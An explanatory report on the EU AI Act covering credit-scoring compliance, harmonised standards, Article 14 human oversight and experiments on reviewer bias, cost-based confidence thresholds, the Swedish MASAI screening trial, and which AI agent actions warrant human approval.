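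The bank then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, using a form that the AI Office has to design. The bank does not have to wait for approval. An assessment that found a serious risk to recent immigrants, for example, would not in itself stop the bank from using the model, but it would give the authority a reason to ask questions. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article, argues that countries may demand more of public bodies than Article 27 does, whereas the duties of providers are fully harmonised across the EU.

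Public authorities also have to register their use of a system, and their entries are where the public can learn most about its effects. The form that DATUREX reproduces requires a link to the provider's entry, a summary of the findings on fundamental rights and, where there is one, a summary of the data protection assessment. A private bank does not have to register, so its customers may never see its findings on fundamental rights. Police and migration authorities register in the restricted section, where the form leaves out both summaries.

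### When a retrained model needs a new assessment

Credit models go out of date as incomes, prices and borrowing habits change. Suppose the company retrains its model every three months on recent repayments. After a substantial modification, the company would have to assess the model again, even if it no longer sold the model and only existing customers still used it.

The company could avoid this by stating in advance, in its technical documentation, that it will retrain the model quarterly with the same method and the same kinds of data, and release a new version only if it passes the original tests. Retraining under that plan would not count as a substantial modification. The US has a comparable arrangement for medical devices.

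Article 43 exempts planned changes from a new conformity assessment if the system "continues to learn" after release. That phrase fits a model that updates itself in use better than one that engineers retrain and then send out. The distinction probably makes no difference, because the definition of "substantial modification" in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), a copy of the original Act, excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment.

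Suppose a recession begins, and the next version rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men by five percentage points, when the plan permits two. The plan does not cover this version, and the company should not release it. Fixing the problem by adding a new data source, such as applicants' bank transactions, would be an unplanned change. The new data could affect the model's accuracy and its treatment of different groups, so a new assessment is probably necessary. Selling the same score to insurers for pricing life insurance would more clearly require one, because the purpose changes.

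This approach rewards vague planning as well as careful planning. A company could write that it will retrain "as necessary on relevant data" and later argue that it foresaw almost any change. A notified body might object to such a plan before release, but no notified body assesses credit scoring systems, so the objection would have to come from a market surveillance authority, possibly years later.

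The bank can also change the model, and may then become its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways in which this can happen:

1. The bank puts its own name or trademark on the model. A contract can leave the provider's duties with the original company.
2. The bank makes a substantial modification, for example by retraining the model on its own customers in a way that the original assessment did not foresee.
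3. The bank takes a system that was not high-risk, such as one that predicts which customers will respond to an advert, and uses it to decide who gets a loan.

In any of these cases, the bank takes on all the duties in the first part of this process, from the risk file to registration, and the original company is no longer the provider of that version. The July amendment specifies the help the original company must give the bank, such as information about known failure modes and access for testing, and introduces fines for companies that don't cooperate. The exception for companies that rule out high-risk use would hardly work for a credit model, which was high-risk from the start, but is more useful to the seller of the advertising system.

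### Models already on the market

The high-risk rules begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, a system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that sells its system before then can therefore avoid the rules for a long time.

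The exemption also covers copies sold later, as long as the design stays the same. If one bank lawfully receives the model in November 2027, the company can keep selling it to other banks from 2028 without an assessment. The exemption has no end date for private customers, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design is unchanged. The Commission's FAQ, which predates the amendment, gives 31 December 2030, but that is the Act's date for parts of certain large EU databases, and the text of the regulation prevails.

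This gives providers a reason to launch in 2027, but the advantage is hard to exploit in credit scoring because a model that never changes gradually gets worse. It therefore matters whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. The recitals of the 2024 Act treat "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but that test depends on what the provider planned in its initial assessment, which an old model never had. The better reading is probably that routine retraining with the same method and the same kinds of data leaves the design unchanged. On that reading, a bank could still be using a 2027 model well into the 2030s, retrained on fresh data but without a risk file or declaration.

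### How far the standards have got

Harmonised standards are meant to specify what a good risk file or bias test looks like. The European Commission has requested them in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and quality management. A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC drafts them, with experts from industry, universities and civil society. Commission officials attend but don't draft. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply, so an authority has to prove that it doesn't.

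EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* records its approval in June 2026, and *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), also from CEN-CENELEC, announced its publication at the end of July. Some trackers give an October date, which refers to a later step. Digital Policy Alert lists 14 October as the day the standard came into force.

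A published standard becomes harmonised in the legal sense only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and had it cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286 does not appear to have been cited there by early December, although Digital Policy Alert calls it harmonised. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from before publication, marked it "Not Harmonized". Until the standard is cited, the company can use it as a guide but gets no presumption of conformity from it. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, would not be a substitute, because the Commission considers that standard's aims too different from those of the Act.

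CEN and CENELEC present the standard as a stronger safeguard for consumers against unsafe or unfair AI. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, took part in writing it. The standard seems to protect consumers only indirectly. A credit-scoring company with good procedures is more likely to notice that its model treats women worse, but it will still need the standards on data and accuracy to know how large a difference is unacceptable.

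These committees will in practice decide much of what the Act requires, so how they work matters. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the organisations develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A rejected borrower has little chance of influencing a standard if its drafting is hard to follow.

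### What compliance costs, and whether the delay was justified

Official cost figures are scarce. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The estimate covers the costs that the Act adds to what a provider would have spent anyway. A bank with ten such models would pay about €240,000 to €400,000, which is small beside the losses from a bad lending model. A start-up with one product and no revenue would find even the lower figure harder to pay. Costs also depend on how much of the work a company already does, and banks have long had to document and test their credit models.

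The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing the late standards and slow progress in setting up the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. A company that guessed at the requirements in 2026 might have had to redo its tests and documents once the standards arrived. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported in June that banks were glad of the extra time.

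*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act regulates too much and requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has only delayed the problem. Other critics worry that the rules will be weakened further or never properly enforced. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

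The case for delay is strongest for biometrics, because without standards every provider needs a notified body, and the system for appointing those bodies was also running late. The case is weaker for credit scoring. Providers assess themselves with or without standards, and they can do most of the work without them, such as checking whether a model rejects reliable borrowers from one group more often. The €40,400 figure also leaves out the delay's effect on people applying for credit. An applicant whom a bank refuses in early 2027 still has rights under data protection law, but the model behind the refusal need not have passed any of the Act's tests.

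The Commission had proposed starting the rules once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 16 months after the original date for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for products. The final law dropped the readiness condition and made the latest dates the start dates. Companies now know when they must comply, but the rules will start even if the standards are late again. Some of the promised support will also arrive close to the deadline. The technical documentation must include a monitoring plan, and the Commission's template for it is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the credit-scoring company needs a finished file.

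## The EU human oversight duty and experiments on human reviewers

Even a hiring tool that passes all its tests will rank some applicants wrongly, and the AI Act relies on people to catch such mistakes while the tool is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter choosing a store manager with a tool built to select shop assistants.

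### What Article 14 requires

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A hiring tool could block a rejection until a recruiter has opened the applicant's CV. Its instructions could also require the retailer to have a second recruiter recheck a sample of rejections every month. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

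Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A recruiter should know that the tool reads foreign qualifications poorly, for example, and notice if it stops shortlisting anyone over 50.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when they have evidence that it is wrong.
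3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that an applicant meets 80% of the listed criteria or ranks above 80% of the other applicants.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter might ignore the ranking, put forward someone the tool placed last, or withdraw a rejection that has already gone out.
5. Intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a hiring tool, new applications could simply wait in a queue. A factory robot may first have to put down what it is carrying.

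Recital 73, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, adds that systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that guide the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene.

These requirements concern what overseers are able to do. A recruiter must be able to override a ranking, but Article 14 does not say how many rankings the recruiter has to check or how carefully. The requirement on automation bias is weaker still, since the provider only has to help overseers stay aware of the bias, not show that they resist it.

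Proving that a reviewer was biased would be difficult anyway. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, points out that this requires knowing the correct decision, and an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The paper also argues that a recruiter overseeing the system is not bound by the provider's statistical measure of fairness and should consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more on context. A recruiter could therefore be right to reject a shortlist that passed the provider's fairness test, but would have no agreed number to support the decision.

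Understanding the system is especially hard when the provider has built it on another company's closed language model, because the provider may not know the system's limitations and so can't explain them to recruiters. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank on a checklist for such tools. They found that the tool's provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, which makes it hard for the employer to oversee the tool.

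### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a banned fan's photo, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under recital 73, they may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system.

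The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers a second check disproportionate. This large exception removes the safeguard where a mistake could do the most damage, because a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest. Another provision partly compensates for this. According to the European Commission, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, for example from recorded footage.

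A second reviewer helps only if they judge independently. Two guards who both see "98% match" before they compare the faces may well make the same mistake.

### What the deployer has to provide

Article 26(2) requires the deployer's overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. An overseer can have some of these without the others. For example, a junior recruiter may know the tool well but have little real authority if they must explain every override to the manager who bought it.

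The Act lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, and it sets no maximum caseload. A recruiter who must review 600 applications in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU institutions, recommends in a briefing that reviewers have enough time and fair working conditions. It also warns against assuming that reviewers can do the task or have suitable intentions.

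The organisation has to act on what its reviewers find. If the retailer has reason to believe the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A recruiter who notices that the tool rejects nearly all applicants with foreign degrees therefore needs someone to report the pattern to, as well as a button to override each rejection.

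### The draft standard

A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, may eventually supply some of the missing detail. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes it as a standard for all sectors, aimed mainly at organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. According to the German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public enquiry until 7 October.

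CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided that AI standards can skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry. If the oversight standard takes this route, comments from the enquiry will affect only its next version. The oversight standard does not appear to have been finalised by early December, so it cannot yet give a presumption of conformity.

DIN's published contents list suggests a more practical document than Article 14. It includes clauses on how quickly a person has to react, on overloaded overseers, and on situations where no human could technically intervene in real time. For biometric identification, it covers the independence of reviewers and ways to stop a system from releasing unreviewed matches. The clause on testing for automation bias could matter most, because Article 14 mentions only awareness of it.

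### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

*Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal website In Principle, lists three models of oversight from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines. They are usually known as human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

A bank could use any of these three kinds of oversight for its credit-scoring model. With a human in the loop, a loan officer approves or rejects each application after seeing the score. With a human on the loop, the model decides and an officer monitors the results, ready to step in if, for example, refusals suddenly double. With a human in command, managers decide in advance what the model may do. They might let it approve loans of up to €5,000 but never refuse one.

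Each arrangement has a different weakness. Officers who approve every case may stop reading the files. Someone who monitors totals can miss an injustice to one borrower, and limits set in advance protect only against foreseen problems. Article 14 does not specify which arrangement to use, whereas Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision at its higher impact levels. Many organisations combine arrangements by sending only uncertain cases to a reviewer, an approach that depends on a well-chosen confidence threshold.

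### When a signature does not count

Data protection law, unlike Article 14, tests whether a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. A company might hope to avoid the prohibition by having an employee sign each decision.

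The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A lender refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

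The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's view, nobody would have had to explain the result to OQ, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the lender would generally not have had the information.

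The ruling does not specify how much reliance is too much. It also concerned two separate companies, so it did not settle what happens when one bank both runs the model and employs the officer who signs. The Hamburg data protection authority nevertheless saw wider consequences on the day of the judgment, observing that organisations often use AI systems, much like credit agencies, to prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* notice. The Article 29 Working Party, which then represented Europe's data protection authorities, had already said in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

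A bank can therefore comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22. If its software has a working override button and its officers have had training, the design may satisfy Article 14. But if the officers refuse every applicant with a low score without looking further, the bank will find it hard to argue that a person made the decision.

### What happens when people review biased recommendations

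The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained software to predict who would do well. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

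Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 saw recommendations from the fair version and 477 saw recommendations from the generic one. All participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well. The researchers warned those using the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

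Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair version of the AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one, so the warning made no measurable difference. This is a problem for Article 14(4)(b), which relies on overseers being aware of automation bias.

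However, even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the software, and on average those with AI earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues did not observe automation bias and conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software. Still, the software's modest influence on each choice was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

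The experiment was artificial in that the professionals saw six facts about each applicant, had a few euros at stake and could not be sued for discrimination. In interviews with 13 of them afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. In a real workplace, the employer's instructions might therefore influence reviewers' decisions more than their own sense of fairness does.

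Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a much stronger effect. Their 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview for a job. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* explains that the four qualified candidates had equal credentials and that their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants made their first choices without AI and then saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

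Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral AI. HR Dive reports that their preferences matched the AI's bias when it was moderate, and that their decisions were only slightly less biased than the recommendations when it was severe. They chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. Some remained vulnerable to the bias even if they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

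The difference between the two experiments may come from the candidates. In Wilson and colleagues' study, the qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could use the software as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse candidate. The professionals in the European study compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave them reasons to disagree with the software. Real shortlists contain both situations, but the software had the most influence in the first, which is the one a recruiter faces when choosing between several good applicants.

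*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) offers more favourable evidence, showing that reviewers can make a shortlist fairer than the software did. It examined which candidates recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, and scored each way of recruiting for gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the score rose to 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and ran their own searches reached 0.813, while those who searched after looking at the recommendations scored highest. These two groups of recruiters may have differed, or had different jobs to fill, so the recommendations may not explain the whole difference between their scores.

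An earlier review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as the work of most reviewers under the AI Act does. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

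The experiments in the review date from 2020 to 2023. AI has since become much more capable, so human reviewers would probably lower average accuracy on more tasks now. But oversight has other purposes. A rejected applicant may want a person to hear their objection, and a reviewer who makes the average decision slightly worse could still prevent a rare disaster.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that requirements like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. A government can then adopt software that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject, on the false assurance that an official will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the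 people who chose or built the software.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan, which would need democratic approval before the agency could go ahead.

This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also requires the provider to test the system, examine its data and reduce its risks through design. But Article 14 makes people responsible for the risks that remain after these steps, and no provision explicitly requires evidence that people can handle those risks.

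An assessor could easily check only whether the oversight controls exist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ways to verify human oversight, including confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. It classes all seven as checks of processes and safeguards rather than empirical tests, although its list for robustness includes stress tests. A hiring tool could pass every oversight check even if recruiters never noticed an error.

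*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) makes a similar point about checklists, which are simple to apply but may not reduce the risks. A checklist could also grow endlessly, with items ranging from the skills a reviewer needs to the maximum length of a shift. In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers say the law should require tests of human oversight. They accept that oversight sometimes works, as when child welfare experts corrected erroneous advice from an algorithm. But in their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

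### Designs that help reviewers

The best reply to Green is that some forms of review work better than others. One option is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing people the advice and an explanation. But people liked them less, and an employer that bought a tool to save time may not want its recruiters to read every CV before they see the tool's assessment.

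Another approach is to plant errors. Reviewers of a good system rarely see a mistake, and people are bad at spotting rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people looking for objects in images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later reduced the problem by giving people short bursts of practice with common targets and telling them whether they were right. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Spotting a gun is easier to score than spotting an unfair rejection, but a retailer could plant fictional CVs that the tool has clearly ranked too low.

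The evidence for giving each reviewer fewer cases is less direct. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. None of the hiring experiments above varied the number of cases per person, so they don't support a specific limit. Preparing reviewers may also help. In Wilson and colleagues' study, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes.

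Employers can also measure how often reviewers override the system, provided that it records their changes. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its own experiment, recommends showing decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If recruiters change 1% of rankings, the tool may be excellent or the recruiters may not be reading the CVs. A high rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, because the professionals in that experiment often departed from the software's recommendations and still discriminated. The rate still has legal significance, because the finding in the SCHUFA case that a low score almost always led to refusal was in effect a measurement of how rarely banks overrode the score.

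Planted errors make the figure more informative, because the employer knows which recommendations are wrong. If the retailer adds 20 badly ranked CVs to a month's applications and its recruiters correct two of them, it would find it difficult to argue that they oversee the tool "effectively", as Article 14 requires. However, the Act sets no minimum number of errors they have to catch.

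## Confidence thresholds and approval of an AI agent's actions

Reviewers can properly examine only so many cases, so many organisations let software decide the cases it is most likely to get right and send the rest to a person. A confidence threshold is the level of estimated reliability above which the system acts alone. The AI Act does not set one for any use, although China's rules for chatbots do set pass marks for test answers. The organisation usually has to choose the threshold itself.

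### When a system should act alone

Suppose a council uses software to decide claims for housing support, in a country whose law allows this. The calculation needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the software's decision on a particular claim is right
- *C*, the cost of a wrong decision, here €500, counting the claimant's losses as well as the council's
- *r*, the cost of having an officer review the claim, here €10
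- *h*, the chance that the officer gets the claim wrong, here 0.05

If the software acts alone, the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If an officer reviews the claim, the council pays *r* and still expects to lose *h* × *C* through the officer's mistakes. Acting alone is at least as cheap when

(1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *r* + *hC*

Dividing by *C* and rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ 1 − *h* − *r*/*C*

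With the council's figures, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93. Having an officer review a claim has an expected cost of €35, made up of €10 for the officer's time and €25 for the officer's errors, however likely the software is to be right. Letting the software act alone has an expected cost of €20 if it is 96% likely to be right and €100 if it is 80% likely, so an officer should review the claim in the second case.

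Now suppose the officers are overworked and get one claim in five wrong. With *h* at 0.20, the threshold falls to 0.78, and the software should decide the 80% claim by itself. A worse reviewer lowers the threshold because each review prevents fewer errors for the same €10.

The lower threshold hides a decline in the service. The software is no better than before, but the expected cost of the 80% claim has risen from €35 to €100. The council might present the change as progress, because it now automates more claims and pays for fewer reviews. The formula only compares the two available options, so it cannot show that both are bad. Here the council would do better to improve the reviews. Bringing the officers' error rate back down to 5% would save €75 per reviewed claim, so the council could spend several times as much on each review and still save money.

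The formula has a similar weakness with very serious errors. As *C* grows, *r*/*C* shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches 1 − *h*. The formula therefore never requires the software to be more accurate than the reviewer, however large *C* is. An organisation that wants more protection has to add a safeguard, such as a second reviewer or a rule that the software may never refuse a claim.

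The threshold also depends on whose costs are included. If the council counted only the €50 it spends correcting a mistake and ignored the claimant's losses, the threshold would fall from 0.93 to 0.75. The officers' error rate, *h*, is also hard to measure. Officers review the claims with low confidence scores, which they may find difficult too, and automation bias can lead them to repeat the software's mistakes. An error rate measured in a training exercise with average claims will therefore probably be too low.

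### Calibration and testing

The formula works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. The council can check this by grouping past claims by stated confidence and counting the correct decisions in each group. If the software is right on only 85% of its "95%" claims, letting it act alone costs €75 per claim on average instead of the expected €25, and the council should have sent those claims to an officer.

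Software can be well calibrated on average but badly for some groups. It might be right on 97% of claims from salaried workers and 80% of claims from people with irregular incomes, with a stated confidence of 95% for both. Calibration can also get worse when the benefit rules or the claimants change, so checking it once before launch is not enough.

A test without errors puts an upper limit on the error rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* independent cases all come out right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. After *n* cases without an error, the council can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 1% after 300 cases and 0.1% after 3,000. A single error among the *n* cases raises it to about 4.7/*n*.

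The test cases must be a random sample of those the software will decide alone, and someone must know the right answers. Small groups need their own tests. If refugees make up 2% of claimants, a sample of 300 will contain about six, and even if the software decides all six correctly, its error rate for refugees could still be almost 40%.

### A threshold in Swedish breast screening

A large Swedish trial called MASAI tested a threshold on a decision with much higher stakes. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. This finds more cancers than a single reading, but radiologists are scarce and it takes up a lot of their time. In the trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination.

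*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial of software that scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

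The score ranked examinations by risk rather than giving a probability of cancer. The software's makers had set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score. A 10 therefore meant that an examination was among the riskiest. In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in 72 of every 1,000 women with a score of 10. The score still worked well for deciding which examinations needed a second reader. In the AI group, 92% of examinations needed only one reader, and the remaining 8% included 208 of the 244 cancers found.

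The interim analysis was also a safety check. Before the trial, the researchers decided they could stop it if the AI group did not have more than three cancers detected per 1,000 women. The group's detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for all but 19 of the 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

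| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

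Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. The trial was designed to show that the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers than the control group. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the trial's aim but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

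The trial tested the whole arrangement, so the extra cancers may not have been found because of the threshold. The scores and marks probably helped radiologists notice them. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm. All the readings took place at one Swedish centre with one AI system, and nearly all the radiologists had more than two years' experience. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists regard the software as safe.

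At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI. In the interim results, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations for each cancer found among women with scores of 1 to 7, compared with 212 among women with scores of 8 and 9. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer for the lowest scores and about four hours for the middle ones. A health service that lets software clear the lowest scores without a radiologist is in effect deciding that those 100 hours are better used elsewhere.

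*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used past examinations of 99,489 women in Norway's screening programme to estimate what would have happened if no radiologist had read examinations with low AI scores. Excluding scores of 1 to 5 would have cut the number to read by 55% and missed 15 of the 688 cancers the programme found. Excluding scores of 6 and 7 as well would have cut the number by 71% and missed 21 cancers in total. The higher cut-off would therefore have missed one more cancer for about every 2,550 additional examinations left unread.

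### Which of an agent's actions need approval

A screening system produces one result per examination, whereas an AI agent completes a task through many actions, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages, and chooses each step as it goes. The chance of a mistake grows with each action. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-action task without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

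Asking a person to approve all 50 actions would be slow, and most of the mistakes would be trivial. The threshold formula can help identify which actions need approval. Approval costs about the same for every action, but an error can cost almost nothing, as when an agent opens the wrong file, or a great deal, as when it deletes a customer database. If an approval takes 50 cents' worth of someone's time, it isn't worth requesting one to prevent a 20-cent mistake, even if the mistake is certain. Agents rarely provide a calibrated probability for each action, so organisations mostly sort actions by the damage an error could do.

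Singapore has official but non-binding guidance on how to do this. The digital ministry's January announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presented it as the first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The May version from the media and technology regulator, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

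Several of the framework's risk factors concern the damage an error could do. One is reversibility. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to a customer. Another is reach, meaning which systems the agent can enter and whether it can change them or only read them. The damage also depends on the setting, because a wrong payment does more harm than a poor summary of an internal meeting. Access to sensitive data raises the risk even if the agent only reads it, since nobody can undo a leak.

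Applied to common actions, these factors give roughly the following result, though the right treatment depends on the organisation.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an ordinary project file | Nothing to undo | No approval |
| Editing a draft or a file with saved versions | Yes | No approval, or one approval per session |
| Sending a message outside the organisation | No | Approval |
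| Making a payment | Often not | Approval, sometimes only above a set amount |
| Permanently deleting data | No | Approval |
| Changing a live ("production") system | Sometimes, but users may already have suffered | Approval, or a person does it |

IMDA also recommends requiring approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain price. The framework treats recruitment as high-impact and gives the example of a company whose agents assess candidates but leave shortlisting and final selection to people.

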